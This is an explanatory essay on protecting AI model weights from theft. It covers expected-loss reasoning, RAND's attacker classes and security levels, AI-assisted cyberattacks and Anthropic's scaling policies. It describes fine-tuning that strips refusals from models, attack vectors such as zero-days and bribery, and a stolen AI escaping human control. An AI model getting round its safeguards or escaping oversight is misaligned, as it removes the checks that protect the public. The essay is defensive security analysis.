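# How strictly AI developers should guard model weights when the loss from theft is hard to price

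## What a stolen model would cost, and who would bear it

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copied the file would have the model. Computers set the weights during training, adjusting them repeatedly until the model's output fits its training data. The finished model uses them to calculate everything it produces, from software to answers about chemistry. Developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, mostly keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access through servers they control.

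A developer therefore has to decide how much money and research speed to give up to prevent such a theft. Most companies make similar decisions by comparing the cost of protection with the loss they expect to avoid. The comparison is harder for AI because part of the loss is a small and disputed chance of catastrophe, which would mostly harm people outside the company.

### Why a copy is enough

A model's weights are the product of nearly everything expensive that goes into making it. In a study of how to protect weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) listed these inputs as computing power, training data and improvements in the training method. A rival needs all three to reproduce the weights, but a thief needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure of the calculation that uses the weights), which the thief might be able to work out from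 the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a leading model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and running a model is still far cheaper than making one.

The safeguards do not survive the theft either. Some, such as filters that screen requests and monitoring that picks out suspicious accounts, run on the developer's servers and are not part of the stolen weights. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who can alter the weights can train the refusals away. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM demonstrated this some years ago, as Stanford HAI recounts. *Illusory Safety* (2025) repeated the exercise on DeepSeek's R1 and on the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allowed customers to fine-tune (train further on their own examples).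 After fine-tuning, the models complied with most requests for help with terrorism, fraud and cyberattacks. A thief with the full weights has more access than those customers, who had only what the developers chose to sell.

Nobody can reverse the theft of model weights. A company can change stolen passwords, but stolen weights keep working wherever they are, and whoever holds them can make more copies. By 2024, RAND knew of one model, then among the best in the world, that had leaked permanently, and of a second that arguably counts as another such case. The press reports it cited concerned a language model from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. The developer's only remedy is to train a better model, which may win back customers. Neither that nor security added after the theft removes any dangerous ability from the stolen copy.

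### Four parts of the loss

A developer whose model is stolen still has its own copy but loses exclusivity, so it needs to train a replacement only if it wants a model that nobody else has. Markets price the cost of a replacement well. In a 2024 study by the research group Epoch AI, hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of development cost, staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy the small remainder, and developers buy all three at known prices. RAND quoted training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though these figures are now dated. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released.

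Even that figure needs care, because it was only part of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing that year. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Repeating a known training recipe would cost something like the $500 million, but a developer would need a better recipe to regain exclusivity, and finding one would presumably cost a good deal more. Budgets have also grown since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that includes more than training.

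The lost commercial lead can also be priced, but less precisely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11 per cent, which makes roughly $1.8 billion of adjusted operating profit in three months. A theft would put only some of it at risk. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, says that leads on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, have a half-life of six to twelve months, so much of the lead would soon have gone anyway. PitchBook adds that the cost of switching suppliers, which keeps customers in place, does not fade in the same way. Stealing the weights would not give a thief Anthropic's customers, and a foreign intelligence service may not want to sell anything. However, the most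 valuable weights may not be earning revenue yet. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than the best one Anthropic then offered.

Harm done with a stolen copy falls on people other than the developer. In a statement of its position on models with published weights, Anthropic worries most about authoritarian states using powerful AI for their armies and for surveillance, and then about cyber and biological misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A stolen copy of such a model would lack the safeguards that the developer thought necessary before release.

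Some of this harm can be priced afterwards, when a hospital pays to rebuild its network or a court awards damages. But to recover their losses from the developer, victims would have to trace the attack to the stolen model and persuade a court that the developer should pay. Only the harm added by the theft can be attributed to it, since rivals can reach similar abilities in other ways. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports one of these, copying a model's behaviour from its answers.

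A stolen model could also lead to a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control after the thief has removed its restraints. No market prices such a loss. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly of the whole industry. Insurance can fall short even for much smaller losses. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes that the company's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Linked claims are also a problem for insurers. According to The Decoder, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not a thousand or more linked claims. Insurance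 works by pooling losses that mostly happen at different times to different people, but copies of one stolen model could do the same damage in many places at once.

The probability of the loss is as hard to estimate as its size. Nolan cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity. Others in the field put the chance far lower. Amodei's estimate also covers every way that could happen, so even someone who accepted it would not know how much of the risk comes from stolen weights.

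### Adding up the loss

The usual way to combine such parts is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add the results, which gives the expected loss. The table does this for an imaginary theft. All its numbers are invented, though the commercial ones are of a plausible order of magnitude. The $10 trillion for a catastrophe is less than a tenth of the world's annual output, so it represents something well short of extinction.

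| Part of the loss | Chance, once a theft has happened | Size | Expected loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a replacement | certain | $1 billion | $1 billion | the developer |
| Lost commercial lead | certain | $2 billion | $2 billion | the developer |
| Harm done with the copy | 1 in 5 | $10 billion | $2 billion | mostly others |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | $10 billion | almost wholly others |

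The total is $15 billion, and catastrophe accounts for two thirds of it, although 999 thefts in 1,000 would not lead to one. Suppose that a theft has a 1 in 20 chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is then $750 million a year, and this is the most that perfect protection could be worth to a decision-maker who simply follows the sum. (Real protection is imperfect, and economists have a formula for how much of an expected loss it pays to spend on prevention.)

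A developer that counted only its own losses would arrive at $3 billion per theft, or $150 million a year, for training a replacement and losing its lead. The remaining $600 million or so a year is external cost, which falls on people other than the developer deciding how much to spend. RAND makes the same distinction without figures, noting that developers have always had a commercial reason to guard their models and that the security of the wider public is an additional one.

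Making the developer liable for everything would narrow the gap but not close it, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Anthropic's cash, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion, would cover a little over 1 per cent of the imaginary catastrophe. Corporate purpose might close some of the remaining gap. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and a stated public purpose. But this obligation does not specify how much weight each should get, so a board could meet it in good faith by spending either $200 million or $700 million a year.

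The catastrophe row is an example of tail risk, the chance of an outcome that is very unlikely and very large. Experience teaches us little about such risks. In the example, the annual chance of catastrophe is 1 in 20,000. Someone who thinks the true figure is ten times higher would still put the chance of a decade without one at 99.5 per cent, so ten quiet years would be little evidence for either estimate. Yet the budget depends heavily on which estimate is right. If the chance of catastrophe after a theft is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss drops to $300 million a year. At 1 in 100, it rises to more than $5 billion.

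A sceptic can fairly object that anyone who wants a bigger security budget can justify one by writing a bigger number in the last row. But deleting the row until someone has evidence for it would amount to entering a probability of zero, which also lacks evidence.

### What protection costs

Guarding the weights, on the other hand, takes money and slows research. The money pays for security staff, special hardware, guarded buildings and outside testers. It may be the lesser problem for the richest developers. The example's $750 million a year would be about 2 per cent of Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

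Slower research is harder to budget for. Researchers run experiments on the weights, alter them and move them between machines, and each approval or locked-down computer takes some of their time. How much depends on how the security measures are designed. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights, so a developer can let staff work through interfaces that resist copying. It also notes that commercial models have to be available online, which limits how far anyone can isolate them.

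Delay would erode the same fading lead that theft would damage. If a lead halves in six to twelve months, a one-month delay uses up roughly 6 to 11 per cent of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that added safety testing could affect its competitive position. Security that held up research for as long would presumably have a similar effect. The damage could also compound. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models come to speed up the development of their successors. A developer in that position loses more than a month's work from a month's delay.

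How much security requires in money, and how much it slows research, depends on whom the developer is trying to stop. Outsiders have to break in, and they range from lone hackers to the intelligence services of large states (RAND sorts them into five classes, with a security level to match each). Insiders already have access through their work. Keeping outsiders out largely takes money, whereas controls on insiders tend to slow research more because they directly affect the people doing it. The line between the groups is not firm, since an outsider can bribe an employee or steal a password. The size of the weights helps against both groups, because a leading model's weights run to terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to notice than an engineer leaving with the architecture memorized.

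A developer can get quotes for the hardware, measure how long an approval takes, and make a reasonable guess at what its lead is worth. It has no comparable way to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and the budget in the example depended on that number. How should a developer choose a level of protection when the largest term in the sum is the one it knows least about?

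## The RAND scale of attackers and security levels

A developer that cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe can still ask which attackers its security would have to stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) draws on the expertise of professional hackers and defenders to define two matching scales. The first sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and skill behind them. The second has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class of attack with the same number.

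### How the researchers built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people. Six were government information security specialists, six were prominent security specialists from industry, and two were experts on insider threats. The other 18 were current or former employees of leading AI companies. More than half of the interviewees therefore had first-hand knowledge of such companies, though many of them would also be affected by the study's recommendations.

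The researchers then listed 38 ways someone might steal model weights, or attack vectors, in nine categories. Some are familiar from ordinary cybercrime, such as running unauthorised code on a company's machines or stealing passwords. Others involve corrupting a supplier, getting into a building, or bribing or blackmailing an employee. RAND normally included a vector only if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in a real attack. It also included some that most of the commenting experts thought were new but likely, mainly ones specific to AI. It added a few advanced vectors that several experts said had been used in real cases, although there was no public evidence of this.

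Next, the experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers showed them draft scores, collected objections, revised the scores and held workshops where the experts could debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore rounded and are averages only in a loose sense; RAND calls them a "center of mass" of expert opinion. The researchers overruled an expert only when the facts contradicted the claim, for example when an expert called an attack infeasible for a class that had already carried it out several times.

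### Five classes of attacker

The figures in the table are upper limits, so each class includes operations that are about as capable as the one described or somewhat less capable.

| Class | People | Time | Total budget | What they start with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with limited professional expertise | several days | $1,000 | nothing | hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | one broadly capable specialist | several weeks | $10,000 | personal attack infrastructure | professional hackers working alone |
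| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, or an insider | several months | $1 million | major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications | many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
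| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | state infrastructure and access built up over decades | the few operations that the most capable states care about most |

These are classes of operation, so one intelligence agency can appear in two rows. According to RAND, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but rarely mount OC5 operations. Whether a developer faces an OC4 or OC5 operation therefore depends on how badly a state wants its model as well as what the state can do.

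The budgets look small compared with the value of what an attacker might take. The roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024 would pay for fifty OC4 operations at $10 million each. One more operation may cost a state even less than that. RAND points out that intelligence services reuse their tools, so each additional attack costs much less than building the capability from scratch.

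OC3 covers both an unhappy researcher with no hacking skill and a group of ten professional criminals. The two have little in common, and RAND put them together only because defending against either takes a similar investment. The measures needed for each overlap only partly, so SL3 includes both sets.

### One attack, five attackers

A zero-day is a flaw that a program's maker does not yet know of, so no fix exists. The feasibility table has a row for attackers who find and use individual zero-days:

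| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of success | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |

The steepest rise comes between the lone professional and the criminal syndicate, and money probably explains much of it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 study, gives market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day. An OC2 attacker could spend the whole budget on one of the cheapest, whereas a syndicate with $1 million has a choice. A separate row, for attackers with a large supply of zero-days, has scores of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. Most syndicates are unlikely to succeed this way, and only states have good odds.

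Each of these percentages is the chance that one operation succeeds at one step against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, not the chance that the weights are stolen. A step succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. A theft that needed three such steps, each with a 70 per cent chance, would succeed about a third of the time if the steps were independent. But an attacker who fails at one step may have another route, and RAND notes that many attempts together are more likely to succeed than any one of them.

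In other rows, the scores from OC1 to OC5 rise differently. For bribing an employee they are 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, so a syndicate (OC3) scores the same as an ordinary intelligence operation (OC4). For getting a spy hired they are 1, 1, 1, 3, 5. RAND counts eight attack vectors that are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but within reach for OC4 or OC5, though its feasibility table seems to show nine. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against any of these vectors.

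### Five levels of protection

The researchers used those scores to draft the security levels, placing each defence against a given vector in the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 on that vector. They then adjusted the lists over several rounds with the experts, partly because defences interact and partly because any one of them may fail. The table gives a few characteristic measures for each level. Each level also includes the measures from all lower levels.

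| Level | Attackers it should stop | Characteristic measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs (OC1) | a second proof of identity at login; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | weights only on servers, never on laptops; compulsory reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
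| SL4 | standard operations by leading intelligence agencies (OC4) | hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption of the weights even while a chip is using them; four independent layers |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | storage on a completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top-secret material; eight independent layers |

The hardware limit on outgoing data at SL4 exploits the large size of the weights. If a machine could send out only one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to leave, which would give defenders time to notice. Some experts told RAND that this limit was extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it both ineffective and very harmful to such work.

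RAND also defines the top level differently. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its class of attacker, or most of it. At SL5, someone could plausibly claim that the system would thwart most operations by its class of attacker. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

A developer cannot reach a higher security level by spending heavily in one area. Excellent software security does not stop an attacker who bribes an employee or finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. RAND therefore generally recommends completing one level before paying for the next, except for developers that need to move up several levels within a few years and have to start the slow measures early. Extra spending may achieve little against a capable attacker until no easy route to the weights remains.

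The cut-off between levels may be too lenient. A score of 1 covers any chance of success from zero to 1 in 5, so the starting rule lets a level omit a defence against a step that would work up to a fifth of the time. That may be reasonable for a company protecting its own profits, but it is harder to justify when the possible loss includes a catastrophe.

### What the scale leaves open

RAND says explicitly that the levels only help to match security measures with the protection those measures are likely to give, and do not imply any required outcome. A developer that has decided to keep out criminal syndicates can use the scale to look up roughly what it needs, but the scale does not determine whether syndicates are the right attackers to plan for, or whether the developer should spend several times as much to keep out states.

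To make that choice by calculation, it would need several more numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, set out what such a calculation involves. Their subject is cyberattacks carried out with AI's help, not the theft of weights, but the structure carries over:

*expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

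The feasibility scores address only the chance that an attempt succeeds. When nine security experts estimated how AI would change each factor, their answers varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm than for the probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a count has no upper limit. The disagreement still makes it harder to turn the scale into a budget, because the scale omits the factors on which the experts differed most. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

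The scores are also less reliable at the higher levels, where the stakes are highest. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and about what the weaker attackers could do, but they disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. One thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, including the most capable states, while another thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The first view implies that any measures beyond SL3 are wasted, and the second implies that those added for SL5 are. RAND's compromise between these views is useful, but it may describe a situation that neither side considers realistic.

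Some of this disagreement comes from secrecy. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone who judges states by their publicly known attacks will underestimate them, and RAND warns that its own assessment may be too low, partly for this reason. Most of the analysis assumes a foreign state working in secret. A developer whose own government is willing to act against it at home would find it much harder to protect its weights.

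The five classes are points on a continuum, and the gaps between them are uneven. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. A $100 million operation falls between OC4 and OC5, and a developer at SL4 could not tell from the scale how it would fare against one. The scale also combines skill, staff, money and access into a single number, although an attacker can be strong in one and weak in another, as insiders are.

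### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, are also worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to them, drawing on 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They kept the five classes of attacker and listed 44 attack vectors, 38 from the earlier study and six new. Most of the new ones involve surveillance from inside or outside a building, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, or learning from former employees.

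They also defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each builds on the weight security level with the same number, but a developer can aim for different levels for its weights and its insights. For example, it might protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thought attackers mainly wanted the weights.

A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but an idea may take only a few sentences to explain, and copies of it exist in code, documents, messages and the memories of everyone who works with it. Valuable ideas take up no more space than trivial ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which someone could have given away in an overheard phone call. Limiting how fast data can leave a machine would not prevent that kind of leak.

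Because developers cannot lock ideas in one place, the main defence is to divide them up so that few people know everything. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and at ISL4 encryption separates the compartments. At ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff face travel restrictions and perhaps living quarters on site. Research often advances by combining ideas from different areas, so these rules slow it down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights.

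Unlike stolen weights, a stolen insight is useful mainly to someone with the computers, data and engineers to act on it, but such a rival can apply it to one model after another. The gains can be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A developer worried about a well-funded competitor or a major state might therefore get less protection than it expects from securing its weights to SL4 if it guards its ideas loosely. For a developer worried mainly about terrorists, who could run a model but not train one, guarding the weights matters more.

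The experts largely accepted that the strictest measures were costly and that strong protection required them. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost in a particular organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to the developer, as the 2024 study did.

### Whether AI moves attackers up the scale

The classes are based on people, time and money, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) can replace much of all three. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that could run whole attack campaigns, lists starting extra copies of itself as something such a system might do. If one person with enough computing power can do the work of ten professionals, the number of people no longer distinguishes OC2 from OC3.

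Evidence for this was weak until recently. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI models from 2025. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technically trained participants. But most differences across the trial were too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

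A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with simple instructions that reflected no real knowledge of hacking. Using models available to the public in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour and the whole set for less than $20, well within the several days and $1,000 available to an OC1 attacker. Nobody was watching the targets for intruders or responding to them, so the result shows what an unskilled person can now do to a neglected system, but it is much weaker evidence of what they could do to a developer with a competent security team.

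Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator, each of whom used AI to run a campaign against many victims. The company's investigators judge that, a year earlier, each campaign would have needed many skilled people. They conclude that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind it. These are the most striking cases the company found, not a typical sample, but they are consistent with its broader figures. Among the attackers it caught using AI, the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of the year it studied.

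Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, has been more reserved about what is new. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, and that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave them only what a typical attacker could already get.

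A week later the agency reported a stronger result, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest test network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The designers had not planted a flaw in the network, so the models had to find their own way in. That is much closer to the skill that separates OC3 and OC4 from the classes below. In 2024, RAND had marked seven of its 38 attack vectors as liable to change very rapidly. These included password cracking and attacks specific to AI systems, but not finding zero-days.

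Even so, a lone attacker with such a model would not match an intelligence agency. OC4 and OC5 operations also draw on legal cover, intercepted communications, people who can enter buildings and recruit employees, and, at the very top, access built up over decades. AI supplies none of these directly. The evidence so far suggests that it brings weak attackers closer to OC3 in software attacks but leaves most of the gap between OC3 and state attackers.

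AI helps states too, so the gap between them and weaker attackers need not close, even in software. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that attackers have had trouble assembling enough experts to run sophisticated operations at scale. If AI eases that shortage, a state that could run 100 OC4 operations a year might run many more, and a developer that was once too low a priority could become a target. When Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, AI raised the expected harm in seven but did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

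Defenders have the same tools. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. This could especially hurt states that stockpile zero-days. A 2017 study cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that a zero-day survived for 6.9 years on average before an outsider disclosed it, which makes a stockpile worth keeping. If AI finds the same flaws within months, the stockpile loses value. Nobody yet knows whether these tools will help attackers or defenders more, and the answer may differ between a developer that installs fixes within hours and one that takes weeks.

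AI is also unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally, according to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). A criminal with better tools may still prefer to steal payment cards, which are easier to sell than a model that needs a data centre to run. However, a stolen model could itself be used for further attacks. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI access had requests refused, which slowed them down. A thief who had trained the refusals out of a stolen model would not face that delay.

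When a developer chooses a security level, the number of attempts it faces may matter more than the category of attacker. The imaginary developer with a $15 billion expected loss per theft had a 1 in 20 chance of a theft each year. Five attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, would produce about that chance. If cheap AI tools raised the number of attempts to fifty and the defences stayed as good as before, the annual chance of a theft would be close to 40 per cent, and the expected annual loss would rise from $750 million to about $6 billion. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which exaggerates the increase, since a defence that stops one attack will usually stop others like it. Even with a much smaller increase, a developer could keep every SL3 measure in place and still become less safe.

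## Security thresholds at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

A developer using the RAND scale still has to choose which attackers to stop. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI base that choice on what their models can do. Each has published a policy that requires stronger protection once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, which Anthropic calls a capability threshold. For example, one threshold might be the ability to help a science graduate make a biological weapon, and the matching protection might be enough to keep out criminals but not states.

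With a security threshold, a company doesn't have to put a number on the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe. The threshold can instead depend on something people can test, such as whether a model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. The company still needs some view of the odds to decide how much help is too much and how good the protection should be. But it makes these decisions publicly, before it has a finished model that it badly wants to release.

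A threshold also works differently from a budget, at least as Anthropic's policy applied it until February 2026. The company got no credit for extra security below the threshold, but once above it had to pay whatever the required level cost or stop.

### The ASL-3 standard

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) grouped the company's safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. These are separate from RAND's levels, though the numbers correspond roughly. Each ASL had a deployment standard, against misuse by users, and a security standard, against theft of the weights.

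| What the model can do | Security required in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3, against non-state attackers |
| substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | probably ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined in detail |
| do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
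| dramatically speed up AI progress | at least ASL-4, against state attackers |

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state hackers running broad, untargeted campaigns. It did not cover states that targeted Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or insiders who could get access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic justified excluding the strongest attackers by arguing that a model that helps novices make a known weapon adds little to what a major state can already do, so keeping it from that state prevents little harm.

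This reasoning has a gap because the thief and the eventual user may be different. A state with no use for the model's advice on pathogens might steal it for its programming skill. Novices would then get the model if the state lost control of the copy or published the weights to hurt the developer.

The policy is more convincing in how it handles doubt. Anthropic promised to run a full set of tests whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested fully, or when six months of improvements had accumulated. Testers had to use versions of the model without its trained refusals, since a thief might remove them. If the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold, so it applied ASL-3 protection as a precaution.

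At least up to ASL-3, Anthropic's rule defaulted to protection when people disagreed about the chance of catastrophe, whereas the expected-loss calculation has no default for such disagreements.

Anthropic considered what it could afford when it wrote its policy, although the rule itself contained no price. It expected the ASL-3 standard to need roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees in security and related work, and it judged that all the required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and advance planning.

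Many of the measures behind the standard also appear in RAND's lists. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic said that several people would have to authorise access to the weights, that the access would be temporary, and that only approved software would run on staff computers. It also planned to leave fake weights on its systems as bait to expose anyone who accessed them.

If Anthropic could not meet the standard at once, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those measures also failed, Anthropic said it would delete the weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready. The company expected deletion to be necessary only rarely, but a security team that needed another month could, in principle, delay the company's most valuable project.

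### Version 3.0 and the retreat from SL4

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The table of thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has one column for the company's own plans and another for its recommendations for the whole industry. Protection against states appears only in the industry column. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this arrangement.

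For models that help novices with known chemical or biological weapons, the two columns nearly agree. The company says it will keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them. They differ on the two more dangerous kinds of model:

- The first kind could replace the few experts able to design new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such models roughly at SL4, but promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses.
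- The second could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The recommendation is again roughly SL4. The company's own plan is a list of projects, including research into unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers and a system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats.

Even the recommendation of SL4 is conditional. Anthropic would base the requirement on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, so developers and states inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as likely thieves. This makes sense if the main danger is a reckless group getting the model, but much less sense if a government might sign an agreement and keep spying.

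The new policy also drops fixed lists of controls, which Anthropic had found too rigid for abilities that nobody had seen yet. Instead, a developer should make a strong case that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic acknowledges that people may disagree widely about what a good case looks like. An auditor also cannot check the strength of an argument as directly as a specific control, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data.

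Two new kinds of document are supposed to compensate. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that are not hard commitments, and by April 2026 Anthropic had reported launching the security research projects it had listed as a goal. In risk reports, due every three to six months, the company must describe the dangers of its models and the state of its defences, and explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. This brings back, in each report, much of the comparison that a threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. The policy does not specify how much benefit would justify a given level of risk.

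Anthropic has also revised the thresholds themselves. In February the company treated AI research as dramatically faster if a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under the July wording, Anthropic would have to observe or expect a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much. Automation would also have to be a plausible cause of much of the change. If a normal year brought a ninefold increase in the effective scale of models, a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold increase, because two ninefold steps multiply. (A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold.)

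Under the July version, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were doing most of the work but other sources of progress were running out, so that overall progress stayed level. The company reasons that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. But a thief would presumably care how much research the stolen model could do, and a model that kept progress level by replacing thousands of researchers would be very useful to a rival short of researchers.

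### Whether rivals' conduct excuses weaker security

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted, but each loses by acting alone. It argues that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused to build better defences while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would determine the pace of development. The careful developer would fall behind and lose its ability to study the most capable models and to influence how others behaved. Anthropic concludes that keeping a strict promise alone could make the world less safe.

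Anthropic says its old policy committed it to acceptable levels of risk whatever other developers did. This slightly overstates the commitment, since a footnote let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. The new policy makes dependence on other developers normal rather than an emergency exception. Anthropic also says the situation it fears had not yet arisen when it made the change.

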